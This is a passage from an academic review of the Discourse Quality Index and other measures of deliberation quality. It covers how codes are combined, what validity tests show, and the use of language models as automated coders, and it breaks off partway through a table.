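Adding the other two respect codes left only nine speeches to analyse, because coders do not apply those codes to every speech. Respect toward demands correlated negatively with every other code, at between −0.43 and −0.83, so Steenbergen and colleagues dropped it. They speculated that Britain's competitive party system was responsible, or that both parties wanted to stress their differences after the 1997 election, and expected the negative relationship to disappear across a wider range of debates. The other four codes correlated almost perfectly, at 0.992 on average. That figure deserves little trust because, with nine speeches and so few possible codes,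 one unusual speech could have changed it a lot.

A later analysis of 29 parliamentary debates, reported by Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs in *Discourse Quality Index*, gives less support for a single score. Sophisticated justification still correlated with appeals to the common good (0.61), but hardly at all with respect toward demands and counterarguments (0.08). Respect correlated instead with constructive politics (0.39). A factor analysis, which looks for groups of codes that rise and fall together, found these two pairs and no single quality behind all four codes.

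Bächtiger and colleagues think the split arises partly because public debates encourage people to give reasons, while closed meetings encourage them to show respect and compromise. A politician on television gains from arguing well but may gain nothing from being fair to an opponent. The analysis doesn't directly contradict the three-code index, because it didn't include respect toward groups, but it weakens the case for adding respect toward counterarguments.

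Citizens at EuroPolis looked more consistent. Gerber and colleagues recorded whether each participant had met each standard at least once in the whole discussion, then analysed the standards like exam questions of varying difficulty. A single scale of ability fitted all of them, even storytelling, the easiest standard, since people who gave sophisticated justifications also told stories. But people who talk more have more chances to meet each standard at least once, so the amount each person spoke could be inflating these correlations too.

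### Totals for the four statements

The four-code index adds the scores for level of justification, the common good, respect toward groups and respect toward counterarguments, so its maximum is 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 9. In the Commons it applied to only ten speeches, which scored between 3 and 9 and averaged 6.6. The four statements about bus fares score as follows.

| Statement | Justification | Common good | Groups | Counterarguments | Total |
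|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: make buses free | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B: keep fares | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| C: make buses free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D, strict coder | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| D, lenient coder | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

A and B want opposite things and get the same total, as intended, because the index scores how people argue and not which side they take. But if a system stored only the 8s, its records would not show whether anyone at the meeting wanted free buses. It would have to store the demands and the reasons with the scores.

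D's score is more troubling. With a lenient coder, D scores higher than both A and B, although its two reasons come from the same saving and it doesn't respond to anyone. The three-code index is even worse because it leaves out the disputed code for counterarguments. D then gets the full 6 from either coder, while A and B get 5 because they don't express admiration for bus riders.

When the codes are summed, respect can make up for missing reasons. Suppose one more speaker says, "Make buses free. I admire bus riders, and the worry about the budget is a fair one." She gives no reason and scores 5, with two points for admiring riders and three for valuing a counterargument. Another speaker gives two complete justifications, mentions neither the common good nor the other side, and scores 4.

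### Other ways to combine the codes

Bächtiger and colleagues draw on research on measuring democracy for advice on choosing a rule. Researchers should add the parts' scores if the parts matter equally, multiply them if each part is necessary, and take the highest score if any one part is sufficient. They therefore need a theory of what good deliberation is, and cannot choose a rule from correlations alone.

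Someone who thinks reasons matter most could use a weighted sum. *AQuA* (2024), for instance, combines many features of online comments into one weighted score. Another option is a minimum rule, which converts each code to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the speech's score.

| Statement | Justification counted twice (maximum 12) | Lowest code (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.5 |
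| B | 11 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| D, strict coder | 9 | 0 |
| D, lenient coder | 12 | 1 |

Counting justification twice puts the speaker with two complete justifications ahead of the merely courteous one, by 7 to 5. It doesn't fix the problem with D, who already has the top code for justification, because no set of weights can recover a difference in substance that isn't recorded in the codes.

The minimum rule prevents courtesy from making up for a low code elsewhere, but it has other problems. One disputed sentence can move D from a tie with C at the bottom, under a strict coder, to the top, under a lenient one. The rule also limits A and B to 0.5 because neither contains a remark for or against bus riders. Multiplying the converted codes gives the same results here.

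Bächtiger and colleagues also try a lexical scale of the type Scudder uses for listening. A participant with no adequate reason scores 0, and one with an adequate reason scores at least 1. A score of 2 also requires a reference to other people's arguments, a 3 requires a sophisticated justification as well, and a 4 further requires the reference to be explicitly respectful. Of 180 participants in EuroPolis, 50 scored 4 and 39 scored 0.

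On this scale B gets a 4 and C a 0, while D gets a 1 or a 4 depending on the coder. A spoke first and had nobody to refer to, so A gets a 1 if the scale is read literally. Speaking first matters less if each score covers everything a person says in a discussion, as it did at EuroPolis, because A would probably speak again.

The remaining option is to report the codes separately as a profile, like the rows of the first table. A good reason to do so, given by Mutz (2008), is that the parts may affect each other. Many reasons delivered with great incivility might leave people less willing to compromise than no deliberation would, and a sum cannot represent that because it counts every reason as a gain. Mutz also expects hearing reasons to help people understand the other side and civility to help them trust each other, so the right weights depend on what the discussion is meant to achieve.

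A profile of separate codes can miss small differences that add up to a detectable one in a total score. In the chat experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot groups clearly outscored the video groups only on the total score. The largest differences on separate codes, for justification, compromise and counterarguments, were each about 0.2 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

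But the same total hid a code on which the model and people barely agreed. The model's totals correlated with people's at 0.70, while its scores for respect toward groups correlated with theirs at only 0.05. A study that reports a total should therefore report the profile too. The profile also seems the better record for learning what people value, since it at least shows whether a speaker scored well by arguing or by being polite.

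### Rescaling, averaging and missing codes

The DQI's indicators have scales of different lengths, so a plain sum contains weights that nobody chose. Justification can contribute three points and the common good only one. Shizgal and colleagues, who note that the DQI has no standard procedure for combining codes, convert every code to a scale from 1 to 4 before averaging:

ỹ = 1 + 3 × (*y* − *y*ₘᵢₙ) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *y*ₘᵢₙ)

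Here *y* is the original code, and *y*ₘᵢₙ and *y*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest codes available for that indicator. They then average each indicator over the *n* segments of a meeting and average the results over the *m* indicators:

C-DQI = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ [(1/*n*) × Σᵢ ỹᵢⱼ]

where ỹᵢⱼ is the converted score of segment *i* on indicator *j*.

A's 3s for justification and counterarguments become 4s, its yes for the common good becomes a 4, and its 1 for respect toward groups becomes 2.5, for an average of 3.63. B gets the same score, C gets 1.63, and D gets 3.25 from a strict coder and 4 from a lenient one. The gap between A and a strictly coded D shrinks from 22 percent of the scale to 13 percent, because ignoring counterarguments can now lower the score by at most a quarter of the scale, down from a third. Weighting the codes equally is still a choice about how much each one counts. Under this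 formula, saying "best for society" once adds as much to the score as going from no reason at all to two complete justifications.

Combining the codes is also difficult when one of them doesn't apply. If a speaker had no counterargument to answer, the speech has no code for answering one, and a researcher must either leave the speech out or fill the gap. The 2003 analysis left out such speeches, which were 46 of the 56. Li and colleagues filled the gap with a 0, so their model gave the same code to people who ignored a counterargument and people who had none to answer.

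This can distort comparisons. Li and colleagues found that the 88 groups whose members all started on the same side scored lower than the 303 with opposing views. People who agree have fewer counterarguments to answer, so at least part of that difference may come from the zeros rather than from poorer discussion.

### What counts as a good score

A score of 8 is higher than a 6, but the index has no threshold for a good score. The political theorist John Dryzek complained in 2007 that the DQI "is just a comparative measure". Setting an absolute standard would mean deciding, for example, what share of speeches must contain a full justification before a debate counts as reasoned.

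Bächtiger and Lindell look for a benchmark in the Swiss committee's debate on languages, especially its four best sequences. They chose this debate because the committee met in private, the issue was not very divisive and the members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. The table gives the percentage of speeches that reached each standard. "Full justification" covers both the sophisticated and the in-depth codes.

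| Debate | Speeches | Full justification | Common good | Explicit respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss committee, four best sequences | 100 | 68 | 31 | 39 |
| Swiss committee, whole debate | 158 | 53 | 22 | 26 |
| Parliamentary debates in four countries | 4,805 (3,202 for the common good) | 39 | 15 | 12 |
| EuroPolis | 943 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The benchmark is useful mainly because it shows that a debate can be very good without coming near full marks. Even in the best sequences, a third of the speeches lacked a full justification and 7 percent were disrespectful. The benchmark also keeps the indicators separate, which avoids the problems of adding them together.

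It is still one debate on one subject, held under conditions that few parliaments can reproduce. The four statements about bus fares show another weakness of a benchmark made of DQI codes, which is that anything that earns the codes can meet it. Three of the four statements have a full justification and three appeal to the common good, so 75 percent reach each standard, well above the best Swiss sequences. Four sentences like D's could score higher than a committee that spent weeks looking for a solution.

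### Quality spread across a debate

An average over speeches reaches its maximum only if every speaker justifies every demand thoroughly, appeals to the common good and shows respect in every speech. Bächtiger and colleagues say even keen advocates of deliberation might consider this impossible. It isn't obviously desirable either. The four speakers at the council meeting average 2.5 for justification. If six more people say only "Keep fares" or "Make buses free", the average falls to 1, even though the council has heard the same arguments and now knows more about what the public wants.

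A single average for a whole meeting can also hide the part of the debate that mattered. John Gastil, who studied small groups, found that they deliberate well only in "brief, brilliant flashes" lasting from a few minutes to perhaps an hour. The Swiss committee's figures fit that description, since its best sequences scored well above the debate as a whole. Plotting the codes in order would show such passages.

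Some theorists go further and assess quality across the whole system of forums through which a decision passes. André Bächtiger and John Parkinson argued in 2019 that the time for a "grand, unified index" was over. In their view, a public parliamentary debate serves its purpose if it gives voters full reasons for what politicians are doing, while respect may matter more in a citizens' panel, and either can be weak where the other is strong without failing. If so, ranking the two by the same total would be a mistake. Fleuß and colleagues similarly object to adding up the scores of separate forums.

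The argument against averaging is persuasive, but it could also be used to defend almost any rude or empty debate on the ground that people are listening and giving reasons somewhere else. Anyone who makes that defence should say where, and show that what people say there reaches the decision-makers.

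## Testing whether a high score means good reasoning

If two coders gave a 3 to every speech longer than five minutes, they would agree perfectly, but their codes would measure length rather than reasoning. To test whether a score is valid, researchers need evidence from outside the codes, and they usually look for three kinds.

A score has construct validity if it varies as its underlying theory predicts. If theorists expect politicians to be more respectful behind closed doors, for example, the respect codes should be higher there. A score has criterion validity if it matches an independent standard, such as a ranking of the same speeches by people who have never seen the codebook, or a result that good reasoning should produce. A score has discriminant validity if it stays the same when something other than the quality of reasoning changes. A speaker who makes the same argument in a different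 accent, or in twice as many words, should get the same code.

Unreliable coding limits every kind of validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Jang and colleagues' two annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.19 for justification. If that were the reliability of a single code, its correlation with any other measure could not exceed 0.44. This figure is only a rough guide, because kappa is not quite the quantity in the formula. Averages over many speeches are more reliable, which is one reason to compare whole groups or debates.

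### Public and private debates

The original case for the index concerned construct validity, meaning whether the DQI captures what philosophers mean by deliberation. In *Conclusion and research outlook*, the last chapter of their book on four legislatures, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) say they would have concluded that it did not if they had been unable to explain theoretically why some debates scored higher than others and what followed from the difference. Variables from the literature on deliberation did explain much of the variation, though the researchers claim only to be "on the right path".

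They found that public and private debates differed, and Himmelroos reports the figures from their book. In public plenary debates, 88 percent of speeches contained a complete justification, 31 percent appealed to the common good and 42 percent were explicitly disrespectful. In private committee meetings, the figures were 60, 9 and 15 percent. This fits the theory that speakers give more reasons in public and show more respect in private.

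But the figures would look much the same if the codes measured only speechmaking and manners. Politicians often prepare public speeches in advance, which makes a complete justification more likely, and they may insult opponents in public because their voters enjoy it. A prediction supports construct validity much more strongly if rival explanations predict something else.

Some predictions have also failed. In *The politics of justification?*, Lord and Tamvaki (2013) applied a revised DQI to debates in the European Parliament. Institutions and members' personal characteristics affected the scores. The nature of the issue did too, but not in the expected direction. The theory may have been wrong about how issues affect deliberation, or the index may have measured deliberation badly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

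The evidence also supports using the separate codes more than it supports combining them into a total score. In both Himmelroos's study of Finnish citizens and the analysis of 29 parliamentary debates, level of justification was associated with appeals to the common good but not with respect, which was associated with reciprocity.

### Do better scores lead to better outcomes?

In *Discourse quality and political decisions* (2003), Markus Spörndli, one of the index's makers, used it to score debates in the German Conference Committee, which looks for a compromise when the two chambers of parliament disagree over a bill. Better discourse strongly predicted more consensual decisions, but it had almost no effect on whether the decisions came closer to ideals of distributive justice. That depended almost entirely on who had the votes.

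The link with consensus is hard to interpret because the prospect of a deal could itself raise a debate's score. Members who expect a deal have good reason to be courteous and to propose compromises, and both can increase the score. The result on justice partly answers a question the index's makers left to later research, whether better discourse produces more just decisions. In this committee it hardly did, but the scores may still be accurate, since people can reason well and lose the vote.

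Other researchers have used changes of opinion as the outcome. At EuroPolis, Gerber and colleagues coded 944 speeches about immigration from 13 of the 25 discussion groups and averaged the justification codes in each group. Participants answered twelve questions about immigrants at the start and end of the event. In groups with better justifications, opinions moved further (a coefficient of 0.130, with a standard error of 0.066), but not in any particular direction (0.008, with a standard error of 0.178). David Sanders had earlier used the participants' own ratings of the discussions and found no link between those ratings and changes of opinion.

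This is some evidence for the external codes, but not strong evidence. The effect barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it comes from 13 groups. Gerber and colleagues chose to test justification partly because it varied between groups, while respect for other people's arguments did not. The study also didn't assign groups to argue well or badly, so groups with more open-minded members may have both given more reasons and changed their minds more.

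In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) randomly assigned 122 students in Geneva to three discussion formats, with four groups in each. In March 2012, the students discussed whether foreigners who had lived there for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. In one format, the moderator asked everyone to take a position at the start and justify it. In another, participants began by introducing themselves and took no position. In the last, they discussed relevant values, principles and facts for about 40 minutes before taking a position.

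| Format | Average size of opinion change (0–10 scale) | Gain in knowledge | Speech acts with relevant considerations | Empty speech acts | Positions justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | 1.03 | 0.071 | 91% | 7% | 85% |
| No position at the start | 1.83 | 0.024 | 81% | 16% | 76% |
| Reflection first | 1.20 | 0.080 | 81% | 15% | 92% |

A speech act counted as empty if it contained no proposal, relevant consideration or question and did not reframe the debate. The groups that began without positions changed their opinions most, had the most empty speech acts and showed no statistically significant gain in knowledge. Their members seem to have been influenced by the opinions of others in their group. In the fitted model, participants became more favourable to foreigners' rights if the median opinion among the others in their group started above 7.7 out of 10, and less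 favourable if it started lower. The other two formats showed no significant effect of this kind.

Baccaro and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between changing opinions and deliberating well. Their evidence is stronger for relevance than for justification. The differences in how often people justified their positions could have been due to chance, and only 6 to 13 percent of speech acts took a position, so there were few justifications to compare. Reflecting first also produced no more relevant considerations than starting without a position.

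Opinion change seems to be a poor criterion for good reasoning. Someone who hears four bad arguments for a bypass should keep her opinion, and she would not be reasoning well if she changed it because everyone else at the table seemed to agree. If opinion change is used as the criterion anyway, EuroPolis supports the DQI's justification code, while Geneva suggests that the discussions with higher scores were worse.

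An experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that, at least among language models, a change of opinion can depend very little on the argument. They built 498 model agents from people's answers to a 2017 Korean poll about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Each agent read an argument against its own position. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own previous remark, 93 percent of the GPT-6-sol agents switched sides, compared with 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when the label named an expert and 18 percent when it named another participant. The argument's wording was the same in every case, so a coder would have given it the same code for justification each time.

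Validity is also a problem for other measures of discussion. Gillespie and Goddard reviewed 123 indicators for online dialogue and found high construct validity (fit with theory) for two qualities, civility and rationality, but low criterion validity (agreement with outside standards) overall. The studies above show the same gap.

### Discussions with nobody listening

A more direct test is to remove the exchange of reasons and see whether the scores fall. Jang and colleagues did this with their simulated Korean citizens. In the normal debates, three agents on each side could read everything said so far. The researchers then ran the same agents alone, so each saw only its own earlier remarks. Two other language models scored the speeches.

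In another comparison, agents were kept from changing sides by being told which side they supported or by having to argue for it in an opening statement. By the end, 47 percent of agents in the ordinary rooms had changed sides, compared with none in the rooms where sides were fixed.

| Score | Debate | Same agents alone | Ordinary rooms | Rooms where nobody changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
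| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.84 | – | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Agents that could not see each other scored at least as high as agents in a debate. Both scoring models gave the isolated agents about 0.2 more for justification, so the difference doesn't come from just one rater. Rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as high as ordinary rooms on every measure except the common good. Agents in those rooms were also more likely to give reasons for both sides (86 percent, compared with 61 percent), which might have been mistaken for open-mindedness.

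The result for justification is not a fault in the code, because people can write a well-argued speech alone, and a code for how fully they justify a demand should give them credit for it. The result for respect is more worrying, because the score evidently doesn't require a speaker to have taken in what anyone else said. An agent that has seen no one else's remarks can still write that the opposing view deserves consideration, and on average the isolated agents scored slightly higher for respect than the agents that had opponents to answer.

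The experiment has a weakness as a test of the index, though. In five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tried, the debates ended with almost the same average split of opinion as the isolated runs. Other agents' arguments apparently had little effect on how the debates ended, so the scores may have been similar because the agents had little real exchange in either condition. A better test would use people who are known to influence each other and compare what they say in a group with what they write alone on the same question.

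The fixed rooms show that nobody can tell from high scores whether the speakers were open to persuasion. They don't show that high scores go with closed minds. After Geneva, we should hesitate to treat a change of side as good in itself.

### Do people's preferences fit their reasons?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), developed by Simon Niemeyer and colleagues, ignores what people say in the discussion. Participants rate a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements about the topic, and rank a few policies. They do this before and after the discussion. The idea is that if two people agree about the considerations, they should also agree about the policies, and if they disagree about one they should disagree about the other to a similar extent. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

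DRI = 1 − (2/*n*ₚ) × Σ |ρ(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − ρ(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|

Here *C*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ are person *i*'s answers on considerations and policies, and ρ is the rank correlation between two people's answers. The sum runs over every pair of people in the group, and *n*ₚ is the number of pairs.

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena discuss bus fares. Priya thinks access to jobs matters most, followed by clean air, the cost to the council and crowding. Tom's order is cost, crowding, clean air and jobs. Lena's is clean air, jobs, cost and crowding, which is close to Priya's. Of the possible policies, Priya ranks free buses first, free travel for people looking for work second, and keeping fares last. Tom ranks the policies in the reverse order. Lena initially does too, because she hasn't thought about how her concern for clean air and jobs should affect her choice of policy. During the discussion she makes the connection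 and adopts Priya's ranking.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies before | Gap before | Agreement on policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya and Tom | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Priya and Lena | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tom and Lena | −0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | −1 | 0.4 |

The average gap falls from 1.2 to 0.27, so the DRI rises from −1.4 to 0.47. The group still splits two to one on fares, but the disagreement now matches what its members care about.

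The example also shows that scores can fall below the range Flechtner states, which is −1 to 1. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so the lowest possible score is −3. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups scored with the same formula, but a reader who thought −1 was the lowest possible score would misjudge how inconsistent a group was.

Flechtner used the DRI to test whether language models that produce high-quality discussions also reason well together. In 1,320 discussions, five model agents talked for two rounds about one of twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their average score on AQuA, an automatic measure of discussion quality, was 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for the human participants at EuroPolis. Their DRI rose by only 0.03, even when the prompt asked them to deliberate well, while it rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The model groups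 gained most on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia (0.24), and their DRI fell on contested topics such as Swiss healthcare reform.

According to Flechtner, the models justified their views and acknowledged each other, but rarely defended incompatible positions. Their answers before the discussion were only about a third as varied as people's. Groups like this can score highly on discussion quality without any real disagreement to resolve.

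The difference between 0.03 and 0.10 is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap. The interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076 for the models and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The human benchmark for AQuA came from EuroPolis, and the one for DRI came from 407 members of the twelve assemblies, so nobody compared the two scores for the same people. Citizens' assemblies also usually last for days and include experts and briefing papers, while the models had two rounds of discussion. The models may have less room to improve if, as Flechtner suggests, they already share an understanding of the issue when they start.

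A gain on the DRI doesn't prove good reasoning either. Suppose Lena had kept her preference for fares and copied Tom's ranking of the considerations to justify it. The DRI would have risen to 0.73, higher than when she changed her preference to match her own concerns.

Flechtner found signs of something similar in a small pilot of 60 discussions, in which agents received contrasting viewpoints based on real participants' answers. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas people moved further on policies. The pilot shows why researchers should report the two kinds of agreement separately, though it isn't an example of the index rewarding rationalisation, because the agents' DRI did not improve.

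### What the index promises to measure

Defenders of the DQI can reply that it measures only how people talk, and that critics fault it for not measuring something else. The original article gives this reply some support. Steenbergen and colleagues based the index's validity on its grounding in theory and did not claim that a high score would go with true premises, fair decisions or consistent preferences.

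On that modest reading, Flechtner's result is not an objection to the DQI, because a group can talk well without making its members' views more consistent. Spörndli's finding about justice is not an objection either.

But Steiner and colleagues, who developed the index, also asked whether the DQI captures the philosophical concept of deliberation, in which people weigh each other's reasons. A description of talk as courteous and well organised doesn't show whether people did this. The code for counterarguments is the hardest to defend as only a description of talk, because it is meant to show whether a speaker takes the other side seriously. Results from the isolated agents suggest that the right phrases can be enough to raise a score for respect.

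The defence therefore works for describing a debate, for example comparing how often two parliaments give reasons, but not for finding out whether a group has thought a question through. That requires a second measure, taken from the participants as well as the transcript.

### Who gets low scores

A score could also be invalid because it rewards the way some groups speak. The first check is whether a low score reflects what people said or how little they said. In the Finnish forum, men made about 50 percent more arguments than women, and people with the most education made about 50 percent more than those with the least, yet Himmelroos found no significant difference in the quality of their contributions. Women at EuroPolis also spoke less than men, but the quality of their arguments was no lower. Studies of forums in Belgium and Kansas did find somewhat lower quality among women and less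 educated people, but they did not report quality in relation to how much each person spoke, so it's hard to know whether they contradict the other two.

Himmelroos also found that people whose opinions on nuclear power were already consistent before the discussion made higher-quality contributions but were no better at considering other people's views. A high score on the justification code may therefore not be a sign of careful thought, because some speakers may score well simply by having settled on a side and collected reasons for it.

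The clearest social difference at EuroPolis was that working-class participants scored lower. On Gerber and colleagues' scale of deliberative ability, they scored 0.39 lower on average, when the remaining differences between individuals had a standard deviation of 0.75. The gap came from southern, central and eastern Europe, which makes it harder to explain as a simple class bias. Working-class participants from western Europe scored about the same as other western Europeans, while those from central and eastern Europe scored about one point below others from their region and gave no sophisticated justifications.

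Translation doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. Coders relied on translations unless someone spoke English, French or German, but other participants from central and eastern Europe also needed translation and did not score lower. Controlling for translation did not change the results either. Gerber and colleagues suspect that inexperience with European politics mattered more than a different culture of speech. They found no effect of gender or education, but they measured education by the age at which people left school or university, which doesn't show who had a degree.

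None of this settles whether the codes are biased, because people from different groups may really differ in how fully they justify their demands. To test for bias, researchers could give coders the same argument in two styles, such as "Night-time vehicle movements would disrupt residents' sleep, so the depot should not open" and "Don't open it. They'd be starting lorries at four, and nobody on our street would sleep." Both connect the depot to lost sleep, so both should get a 2 for justification. If coders gave the second version a 1, that would suggest style was affecting the score.

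### Speakers who don't mean what they say

The DQI doesn't measure sincerity, which Bächtiger and colleagues now list among its blind spots, and this makes its codes much less useful as evidence of what people value. For example, politicians appealed to the common good more than three times as often in plenary debates as in private committees. An audience may make them think harder about everyone's interests, or they may just want to impress voters, but the appeals are coded the same way in either case.

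Among the ordinary citizens at EuroPolis, those with lower deliberative scores were somewhat more likely to say that they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react (a correlation of −0.28). Some of them may have had good reasons for their views but not voiced them, so the coders could not give them credit.

The Geneva experiment shows how much a transcript can differ from what people privately think. In the groups that began with positions, 13 percent of speech acts explicitly argued for extending foreigners' rights and only 2 percent argued against, although private opinions at the start of the experiment varied widely and were only mildly favourable on average. In the groups that began without positions, just 1 percent of speech acts argued against, yet the average participant ended up 1.4 points less favourable on the ten-point scale. Arguing against foreigners'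 rights may have been awkward because 44 percent of the 122 students were foreign citizens.

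## Using language models as raters

Human coders can score only a small share of what people say in politics. Liu notes that most DQI studies cover a few thousand speeches, because each speech needs trained coders and researchers have to code some speeches twice. A language model can apply the same codebook to the whole record of a national parliament, but checking whether its codes are good is much harder.

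### From trained classifiers to prompted models

The first automatic raters were classifiers, programs trained on speeches that people have already coded. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs built classifiers for the DQI with Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo in 2020 and with Michael MacKenzie in 2021, and Neele Falk and Gabriella Lapesa compared several kinds in 2022. A classifier needs many examples of each code, and some codes are rare. In Liu's study of 200 Commons contributions, one of the two coders gave a 3 for justification only once, which is too few examples to train a classifier to recognize that code.

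AQuA (2024) combines 20 indicators of the quality of online comments. Each indicator has its own add-on module for BERT, a small language model, and each module was trained on German comments that experts had coded. An indicator's weight depends on how closely the experts' codes for it matched non-experts' impressions of how deliberative the comments were. The weights therefore partly reflect ordinary readers' tastes, so if politeness impresses those readers more than reasons do, politeness counts for more.

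A classifier may also work less well on text unlike its training data. When Flechtner applied AQuA to discussions between language models, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the human discussions. We can't tell from the scores whether the models' discussions were really that similar or AQuA missed differences between them.

A general-purpose language model can rate speeches without special training. The researcher gives the model the codebook and the speech in a prompt and asks for a code. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge whether statements in online video discussions gave a justification, added something new, expanded the conversation and left room for others to expand it further.

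*Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) tested this approach on the DQI with about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress that experts had already coded. The prompt contained the theory behind the index, the definitions of the codes, some earlier speeches from the debate and between 0 and 100 coded examples. Without examples, GPT-4o's codes differed from the experts' by about 0.67 on average, and those of two cheaper models by just under 1. With 25 examples, DeepSeek Coder 2's average error fell to 0.43, although its error on level of justification rose with more examples.

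Bosley treats an average error of 1 as roughly the performance of a good human coder. That standard is too lenient, because a rater can do much better without reading anything. A program that gave every contribution in Liu's study the most common codes (2 for justification, 1 for respect toward groups and 0 for counterarguments) would have an average error of 0.46 against Liu's own codes. Bosley used congressional speeches and different scales, so this doesn't mean that Bosley's models learned nothing, but some of the gain from examples may have come from learning which codes are common.

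### How a model codes a speech

Liu's procedure is a good example of current practice.

1. The researcher writes a codebook entry for one indicator, with a definition of each code and an example.
2. The model turns the entry into five to seven steps for judging a speech, and the researcher reuses these steps for every speech.
3. The researcher gives the model the entry, the steps and one speech. The model writes two to four sentences explaining which definition the speech fits, and then gives the code.
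4. The researcher repeats the third step five times, because a model's answers vary, and takes the median.
5. Three other models do the same. The researcher takes the median of the four results, and chooses the lower code if the models split evenly between two neighbouring codes.
6. Two people code the same speeches separately, and the researcher compares their codes with the models'.

With 200 speeches, three indicators, four models and five answers each, this takes 12,000 answers.

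Asking about one indicator at a time should make a courteous tone less likely to raise the code for justification. People can also check the written explanations. Liu read 50 of them and found none that contradicted its code, but a model can still choose a code for some other reason and then write an explanation to fit it.

Medians can hide a split between the models. At the bus-fares meeting, D said, "I value every concern raised". A lenient coder scores this remark 3 for respect toward counterarguments, and a strict coder scores it 0. If two models give it 3 and two give it 0, the ordinary median is 1.5, which matches neither reading. Always taking the lower code would give 0, a score a coder might have chosen, but the researcher should still keep all four answers so that readers can see the split.

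Researchers also have to decide how much of the debate to show the model. Liu's prompt contains only the speech being rated. Such a prompt would leave out B's earlier warning of fewer buses, so the model couldn't determine whether C ignored a counterargument or had none to answer. Jang and colleagues gave their raters everything said before the turn being rated. Bosley included the first 500 characters of each of up to four earlier speeches, and cut the speech to be coded at 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words. A speaker would get no credit for a second complete justification that came after the cut.

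### Tests against human coders

Liu combined the codes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The combined codes had an AC1 with Liu's codes of 0.74 for justification, 0.89 for respect toward groups and 0.48 for counterarguments. Liu had decided beforehand that models could replace a human coder if their agreement with Liu was within 0.10 of the collaborator's, and they met this standard on all three indicators.

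However, the collaborator set a low standard. The models and Liu gave the same justification code to 48.5 percent of the contributions, but random codes in the same proportions would have matched on 44 percent. Weighted kappa was 0.10 for justification, 0.23 for respect and 0.10 for counterarguments.

The models agreed much better with the collaborator. They matched on 67 percent of the justification codes, compared with 40 percent expected by chance, and weighted kappa was 0.57. This makes sense if the models were following the written rules, because the collaborator, unlike Liu, had not written them. But the models were prompted to choose the lower code when in doubt, and the collaborator also gave low codes, so the agreement may only reflect a shared tendency to code low. Liu says a third coder could settle the question.

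The models fail Liu's test on two of the three indicators if the collaborator's codes are the standard instead of Liu's. A rater can fail by agreeing with a person too much as well as too little, because very high agreement can mean that the rater is just giving the common codes. The models' AC1 with the collaborator was higher than Liu's own AC1 with the collaborator by 0.09 for justification, with a confidence interval that runs to 0.13, and by 0.29 for counterarguments. High agreement is an odd reason to fault the models, but the result depends on which of the two people we treat as correct.

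The table compares these results with those of two other studies. The last column covers counterarguments for Liu and reciprocity for Jang and colleagues.

| Study | Comparison | Statistic | Justification | Respect | Answering others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Four models combined, with Liu | AC1 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Liu | Four models combined, with Liu | Weighted kappa | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
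| Liu | Four models combined, with the collaborator | Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Shizgal and colleagues | Six models with each other | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.08 | 0.60 | – |
| Jang and colleagues | Two models with each other | Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Jang and colleagues | Each model with each of two people | Weighted kappa | 0.03 to 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.70 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

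*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automatic measures on 3,862 comments under news videos on YouTube and Twitter. The measures included word lists, trained classifiers and three prompted language models (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo). Newer methods generally did better than older ones, but how much better depended on what the researchers were measuring. Methods of the same type also varied a lot, so a researcher can't choose a rater just by picking the newest type.

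*Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, the supplement to the article, shows that the human coders in that study agreed poorly on rationality. Even a model that judged rationality perfectly couldn't match their codes very closely, so a poor result for rationality would be weak evidence that the model judges it badly.

### Codebooks written by a model

Shizgal and colleagues tested whether models would agree more with a codebook written by a model. They had Google's models write one codebook from ten academic papers, two from ten Knesset transcripts (one with instructions in English, the other with instructions in Hebrew), and one from the papers and transcripts together. They also merged and edited the two transcript-based codebooks themselves. Six models then scored 100 other committee transcripts with each codebook and with the DQI.

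| Codebook | Overall alpha | Highest category | Lowest category | Correlation with quality check |
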